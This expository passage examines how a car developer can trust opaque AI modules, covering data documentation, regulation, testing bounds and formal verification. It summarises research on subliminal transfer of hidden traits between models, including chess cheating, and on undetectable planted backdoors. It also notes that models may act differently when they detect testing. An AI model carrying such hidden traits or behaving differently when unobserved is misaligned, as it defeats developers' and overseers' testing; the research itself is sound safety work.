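Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ(T), towards a trait. The student then takes one small step, Δ(S), towards matching the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. Let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs on that input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs have then moved by about *J*Δ(T), and the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ(T). Multiplying the two steps together gives

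Δ(T) · Δ(S) ∝ |*J*Δ(T)|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Since the teacher's step was in the direction that lowers the trait's loss fastest, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, as long as both steps are small.

In a simple example, the teacher and student each have two weights, *a* and *b*, that start at zero. A model's preference for owls is *a*, and its output for number sequences is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 0.1, which also raises its output for numbers to 0.1. The student is then trained to output 0.1 for numbers. Because both weights affect that output equally, training changes them equally, and the student ends up with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.05. It matches the teacher on numbers and has acquired half of the teacher's preference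 for owls.

A student built on another base model might compute its output for numbers as *b* − *a*. Learning to output 0.1 would then give it *a* = −0.05 and *b* = 0.05, so its preference for owls would fall.

The theorem guarantees a direction for one small step but not the size of the effect, which can be zero. Real training takes thousands of steps, so Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a small network through its whole training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

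The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the ones that would have taught it digits directly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the overlap was positive in 78% of the steps, which was enough for the student to learn to recognise digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before but recognised only 10% of digits.

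Ordinary outputs may pass on much less of a trait. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading digits correctly, then trained student networks to copy only the teachers' digit outputs on pictures of digits. A narrow conventional network passed on about 41% of the confusion, wider ones passed on less, and two convolutional networks passed on almost none. Their quantum network passed on about 95%. How much of a trait passes to the student seems to depend on how strongly the weight changes behind it affect the outputs the student copies.

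### How fragile is the effect?

The main dispute is about the training method. Developers often fine-tune a large model with LoRA. This method leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the number experiment with open models and a range of ranks. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with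 8.9% for the original model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of this. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they undid the student's change along that vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. A vector that raises the probability of "cat" in one model has different effects in another, which would explain why traits rarely pass between unrelated models. They saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training such as LoRA.

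Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is too strong in general, because Kitkana and Arora's small network showed it without LoRA. The claim is better supported for language models, but Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results by fine-tuning those models through OpenAI's interface. Even if a problem is limited to LoRA, a developer can't dismiss it for that reason, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning.

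### What inspecting the data leaves open

Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary sentences can also pass on a preference, so the effect isn't limited to number sequences, which have no obvious normal form to check against. They instructed a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love dolphins and had it paraphrase statements on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model judged faithful and that contained no words associated with dolphins. Students trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher.

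The increase was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles, and no human systematically checked the paraphrases.

More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from the teacher. The student answered in French to 23.5% of questions with women's names and to none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students never showed the traits as strongly as their teachers did, and the results varied with the set-up.

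*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a trait from another model even when it trains only on its own answers, if the other model scores them.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that training on number sequences can change how a model processes pictures. They trained student copies of Qwen3-VL on sequences from teacher models with different favourite things. In 53 of 56 students, the activations for unrelated pictures moved towards those for pictures of the teacher's favourite thing.

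The same language model also processes prompts for an image generator, Qwen-Image. When the researchers replaced it with a student whose teacher had a preference for cats, the generator drew cats more often, by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Teachers' preferences for colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures. Someone testing only the generator would have had little reason to suspect that the cause was a list of numbers in the language model's training data.

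A student model may also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. A supplier who knew that the teacher hated cats would have predicted the wrong change in its students.

So even a developer who could read all of a supplier's training data would not know everything the module had learned from it. It would also need to know which models wrote or scored the data, and whether they came from the same base as the module. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing a trait's transfer require knowing the trait in advance. The weights may be more informative than the data. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weights with the base model's and listed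 the words that the change made more likely, which identified the trait of nearly every student. But this method requires both sets of weights, and the traits they tested were simple enough to name in one word.

All of these transfers could happen by accident, but a supplier could also plant behaviour deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier could do this in a way that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs would detect. They also proved that, for some specific learning methods, even full access to the weights and training data would not help detect it.

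### Model cards, scores and legal duties

The developer can't reconstruct a module's history, so it depends on documentation. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 that every model should come with a model card, a short report on its intended uses, its data and its test results under different conditions. Model cards are now common, but a card may rule out the use a developer has in mind. OpenAI's card for CLIP put all deployed uses out of scope, commercial or not, so a developer who builds CLIP into a car can't cite the card in support of that use.

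The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 13 companies averaged about 41 points, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The average was down from 58 a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. The criteria changed between the two editions, and tougher criteria may explain part of the fall. The index also measures only what companies disclose, so a company could get full marks for accurately describing a badly filtered dataset.

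The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the assistant's language model, to supply some documentation. The requirement, in Article 53, has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before it took effect. They must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, including the type and origin of its training data and how the data was selected. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, only have to publish the summary and have a copyright policy, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

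The vision encoder probably falls outside Article 53. The European Commission's guidelines mainly cover models that generate language, images or video, and the encoder produces only embeddings.

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's rules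 for approving vehicles.

### Parts made for an unknown car

The car industry has long bought parts from suppliers that don't know which vehicle the parts will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and about the safety requirements the part has to meet. The company that installs the part must check that these assumptions hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, someone has to change the part or the vehicle.

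For example, the supplier of a brake sensor might assume that the sensor will receive between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, and that the car's computer will stop using it within 20 milliseconds of a fault signal. The carmaker can measure both the voltage and the delay. The supplier can choose sensible limits because its engineers know why the sensor fails outside them.

The supplier of a learned module can state some assumptions just as precisely, but not the ones that matter most for unfamiliar inputs.

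| Assumption about the vision encoder | Can the supplier state it? | Can the developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures arrive at 336 by 336 pixels, with the right normalising constants | Yes, exactly | Yes, in its own code |
| The file is the one the supplier tested | Yes, with a checksum | Yes |
| No model of a named family wrote or scored the training data | Yes, if it kept records | Only by auditing those records |
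| The output does not reveal a patient's race | Only for the probes it tried | Only for the probes it tries |
| Pictures in use resemble the training pictures | Only roughly | Partly, if it can see samples |

The last assumption is the hardest to replace. A voltage is one number with an upper and a lower limit, but a picture is hundreds of thousands of numbers, and no supplier knows which combinations lead to errors. A supplier can list the conditions it tested, such as daylight and dry roads, but it can't promise that everything between those conditions is safe, because it doesn't know why the encoder works in the ones it tested.

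The supplier also has no reason to consider the developer's particular needs, and may never have measured whether the encoder's output preserves the colour of a lamp four pixels wide. The developer can set that requirement itself, for instance that a probe must recover the colour in 99% of the developer's own photographs of lights at least that size, and reject any encoder that fails.

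## How far testing can replace understanding

Even if a supplier discloses little about a module, the developer can still test it. It can show the driving assistant thousands of traffic lights, count the wrong answers and release the assistant if there are few enough. Some philosophers hold that a good record can justify relying on a system that nobody understands. Their argument has three premises:

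1. People are justified in relying on many instruments and drugs without knowing how they work.
2. What justifies them is that these things are reliable.
3. A developer can show that an opaque module is reliable too.

If all three are true, the developer can rely on an opaque module with a good record.

### Aspirin, espresso and simulations

Doctors can know that a drug works without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in 2019 to argue that medical AI needs careful evidence of accuracy more than it needs explanations. Treatments based on plausible explanations can also do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people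 with irregular heartbeats die suddenly more often. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a trial reported in 1989 found that two of them more than doubled the death rate.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned the second premise into a theory about computer simulations that they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They took the idea from Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from a bad machine, makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

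Someone still has to find out which machines are good. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result
- the history of similar methods that worked or failed
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

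They also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting each source, but admit that those reasons may need further reasons and that they can't say where this chain ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a high score isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It reached an AUC of 0.954, where 0.5 is chance. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But Durán points out that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the shape of a face. Critics suggested that the network had mostly learned who was smiling. Testing it on more photographs from the same sources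 would not have revealed this.

For Durán, evidence of reliability includes how well a system fits with scientific knowledge and whether it has survived criticism by other researchers. His theory requires people to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the task makes sense, but not to understand the network's internals. People can easily judge that reading the colour of a traffic light is a sensible task.

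### What people know about their instruments

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, objects that people have better reasons to trust an instrument than that it has worked so far. A Geiger counter works because a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, the electron knocks loose others, and the resulting charge is large enough to measure. Anyone who knows this can predict that the counter will fail if its voltage is too low.

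Early telescopes are a harder case for Duede, because seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified. He replies that the telescope was still connected to what it showed by a physical process that works the same way every time, so astronomers could find its limits by experiment and stay within them. Simulations have a different kind of support, because people chose the equations and the methods for solving them, and know when those methods apply. A trained network has neither kind of support. It runs on a physical computer, but whether its answers are right depends on the rule it learned, and nobody chose that rule or knows its limits.

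He adds that training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use. For example, a connector that relies on the lamp's position and one that relies on its colour could both have a perfect record on upright traffic lights.

Duede allows that networks may be reliable and that scientists may be justified in relying on them, but he thinks the justification has to be of a new kind. His objection is stronger against the comparison with instruments than against the one with drugs, since doctors often know little about why a drug works. But they know something about what might make it fail, such as a damaged liver that can't clear it from the blood. The drug also stays the same molecule for decades, whereas a supplier may update a network every month.

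In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) distinguishes two goals scientists have when they use a tool. Tracking is establishing that its results meet their field's standards, and tracing is following how it arrived at them. A network that detects cancer from non-medical information in the image fails at tracking, however high its score. Testing can expose this without tracing, but only if someone thinks to remove that information, and Ratti notes that such shortcuts are hard to anticipate.

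### Independent checks

How much a tester needs to know about a module's internals depends on what else its answers can be compared with. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examine this for the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produces pictures of black holes. The data are so sparse that many different pictures fit them, and software has to fill the gaps. Researchers published the 2019 picture two years after the observations, and the backlog is a reason to try faster, machine-learning methods.

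Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust an opaque method without explaining it, under certain conditions. The method's training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers must keep track of biases that their choices introduce. They must also test the method on objects they have already studied by other means. To trust it on other objects, they need its results to agree with those of independent methods.

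A search for asteroids in Hubble telescope images shows how testing can replace understanding. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on their findings then reported 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these, or 68%. They didn't need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could recognise one themselves. But they checked only the trails it reported, so the check can't show how many it missed.

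The conditions also rule out some results. PRIMO, a method trained on 30,720 simulated images of black holes, produced an image about twice as sharp as the earlier one. Some of its detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so it comes from the simulations. Doboszewski and Elder consider conclusions drawn from that detail unreliable, because nothing independent can confirm them. The simulations are also imperfect. None matched all eleven facts that astronomers had drawn from observations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and astronomers can't tell which assumption is wrong. A method trained on these simulations may inherit the error.

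In some projects, the network's answer doesn't have to be right. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, separates using a network for discovery from using its output to justify a claim. Mathematicians who suspected a link between geometric and algebraic descriptions of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and three of the geometric properties accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, corrected it, and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would stand even if the network had been right by accident.

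The developer could use the driving assistant to search an archive for unusual traffic lights and have an employee check what it finds. A wrong answer would waste a few seconds of the employee's time. But when a driver asks about the light ahead, no employee checks the answer first, so the developer has to justify relying on such answers before the car leaves the factory.

### Three divided by *n*

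Suppose the developer tests the assistant on *n* traffic lights, chosen independently and at random from those it will meet in use, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

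After 10,000 lights without an error, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. With one error, the limit rises to about 0.047% (4.7/*n* for *n* lights). By the same rule, if 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has liver failure, the drug could still cause it in almost one patient in 1,000.

The trials have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, the developer could collect 10,000 frames in under six minutes by pointing the camera at a single traffic light, but would learn little from them about other lights.

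Duede worries that unusual events are common in many real settings, so a test may seriously underestimate the risk. The formula still holds in such settings, because it counts only failures and does not depend on how the pictures are distributed. But it does not measure how bad a failure is. Two systems can fail equally often even if one misreads parking signs and the other runs red lights.

The formula requires a discouraging amount of testing when failures have to be very rare. The table shows how many failure-free hours a developer needs for 95% confidence and how long they would take to collect.

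| Claim | Failure-free hours | One unit, day and night | 10,000 cars, one hour a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | Less than a day |
| Fewer than one per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 300 days |
| Fewer than one per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 821 years |

Civil aviation limits failures that would destroy an aircraft to about one per billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no one can show by testing that software is this reliable. They also argued that having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output doesn't solve the problem. This helps much less if the versions fail on the same inputs, as with two assistants that may share an encoder, and showing that such rare failures are independent takes as much testing as showing that a single program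 is reliable enough. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

There are three main replies to Butler and Finelli. One is to run many units at once, as in the last column of the table. This works for moderate claims. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than American drivers. That distance no longer seems out of reach, since Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025. But the hours can be combined into one bound on the failure rate only if every car runs the same software, and developers keep changing it. If the failures can kill people, the test would also put the public at risk.

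Another reply is to use simulation, which can provide a million hours of driving in a few days, but the bound then applies to simulated streets. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that used a single simulated galaxy to estimate how much matter the universe contains, to within about 10%. When researchers trained it on galaxies from one simulation, it failed on galaxies from another. A driving network could depend in the same way on some peculiarity of the simulator's roads, so the developer has to test the simulator against real roads.

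The last reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that a module fails less than once in a million hours, and the only alternative is a design fault that makes it fail about once in 10,000 hours. A module with the fault would have a 5% chance of running for 30,000 hours without failing. After such a run, the chance that the module has the fault drops from 10% to about 0.6%, so the developer has good evidence for the one-in-a-million claim after a hundredth of the 3 million hours.

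This result depends heavily on ruling out faults that rarely cause failures. If the fault would cause a failure only once in 100,000 hours, the same run lowers the probability that it exists from 10% to about 8%. An engineer who has read the resizing code can say which faults are possible and how often they would show up, but the developer of a learned module has no such list. Ruling out rare faults therefore requires some of the understanding that testing was supposed to replace.

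### When use differs from the test

The bound holds only for the mix of situations in the test. Suppose that one traffic light in 1,000 in the developer's test city is mounted sideways, and that the assistant misreads a fifth of these but no others. Its failure rate there is 0.02%, so it has about a 14% chance of reading 10,000 lights correctly. If it does, the developer would correctly conclude that the failure rate there is below 0.03%. But in a city where half the lights are sideways, the same assistant would misread one light in ten.

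The developer can adjust the bound if it knows how different the new city is. If no kind of situation is more than *w* times as common in use as it was in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ *w* × failure rate in the test

Sideways lights are 500 times as common in the new city, so the limit rises from 0.03% to 15%. The new limit is correct but of little use. For something that never appeared in the test city, such as a temporary light on a trailer, *w* has no value and no limit can be calculated.

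Testing each condition separately helps, but the number of tests grows quickly when conditions can combine. Ten conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain, darkness and sideways mounting, have 1,024 combinations. At 10,000 lights for each combination, the developer would need more than ten million lights, and it would still have tested only the conditions it thought of.

Handwritten modules can fail for this reason too. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused a navigation module that worked on every flight of the smaller Ariane 4. The module converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which made the value too large, and the module failed.

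Paul Humphreys argues from rare but serious errors of this kind that a high rate of success isn't enough for reliability. Durán answers that such errors occur when some evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. His answer is convincing for Ariane 5, because engineers could have found the limit by reading the code and comparing it with the new flight path. But the developer of a learned module may not discover which evidence was missing until after the failure.

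A system's good record can also depend on where it was tested. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave accurate advice on cancer patients in the United States, although reports suggest some claims about it were exaggerated. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its results matched or came close to those of local doctors.

The system may also change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers cases where a doctor and an AI system disagree. Computational reliabilism suggests that the doctor should defer to the system if it is more reliable, but the paper concludes that this theory can't yet resolve such conflicts. If the supplier has just updated the system, its track record comes from an earlier version, and the doctor may not know how far that record still applies. Some current language models can also sometimes detect that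 they are being tested, and may behave differently when they are not.

### What a proof can cover

Tests sample the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. A verification tool takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a claim about the outputs. It searches for a proof that the claim holds for every permitted input, or for an input that violates the claim.

For example, a tiny network might take a number *x* between −1 and 1 and compute

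*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds the range of each part separately. Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that *y* is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. A more careful method splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive, the second part is 0 and *y* equals *x*. If *x* is negative, the first part is 0 and *y* equals −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the claim is true.

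Splitting into cases always works in principle, but each ReLU unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so, as with finding the smallest circuit, no known method is fast on every network. Practical tools settle most units with quick estimates and split into cases only where they have to.

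Katz and colleagues tried their tool on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units and received a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One rule was that the network must not report that all is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The tool proved some of the rules and found inputs that broke others. Later tools have handled image networks with millions of parameters, and in 2022 the annual competition for such tools included a network with 138 million. How much the inputs may vary matters more than the number of parameters, because a wider range leaves more units undecided. The assistant's language model has billions of parameters and is far beyond what these tools have handled.

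Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program, such as the resizing code, although people sometimes cite it as a reason why nobody can prove how an AI system will behave. The theorem says that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A finite network that turns a picture into a list of numbers is a much simpler case, because it always finishes after a fixed number of steps. There are finitely many pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, so a computer could in theory try them all. In practice this would take far too long, because the number of such pictures has about 816,000 digits.

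Modules that interpret pictures pose a further problem that a faster computer would not solve. The rule for the aircraft was easy to write down because the inputs were distances and angles. To prove that a car's camera system never overlooks a pedestrian, the developer would need a formula that specifies which possible pictures contain one. Such a formula could itself be used as the detector, but nobody has one that covers all the pedestrians people can recognise, including those in coats, in wheelchairs or half hidden behind a van.

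Researchers therefore usually prove something more modest. They take one picture *x* and show that the network *f* gives the same answer for every picture *x*′ that is almost identical to it:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*

If ε is 1/255, each colour value may change by one step out of 255, which people can't see. The proof guarantees that changes this small won't alter the answer for this picture, but the answer may already be wrong. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, the new picture is far outside the range that the proof covers. Some researchers prove a claim about every picture that a generator can produce. Their proofs cover many more pictures, but a real street may contain something that the generator can't produce.

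The developer can still prove useful things about the handwritten modules around a learned one. For example, it could add a few lines of code that pass on the answer "green" only if a separate detector also reports a green light, and otherwise tell the driver that the assistant isn't sure. The developer can prove that this rule holds for every possible picture, but it needs testing to find out how often both detectors mistake the same red light for green.
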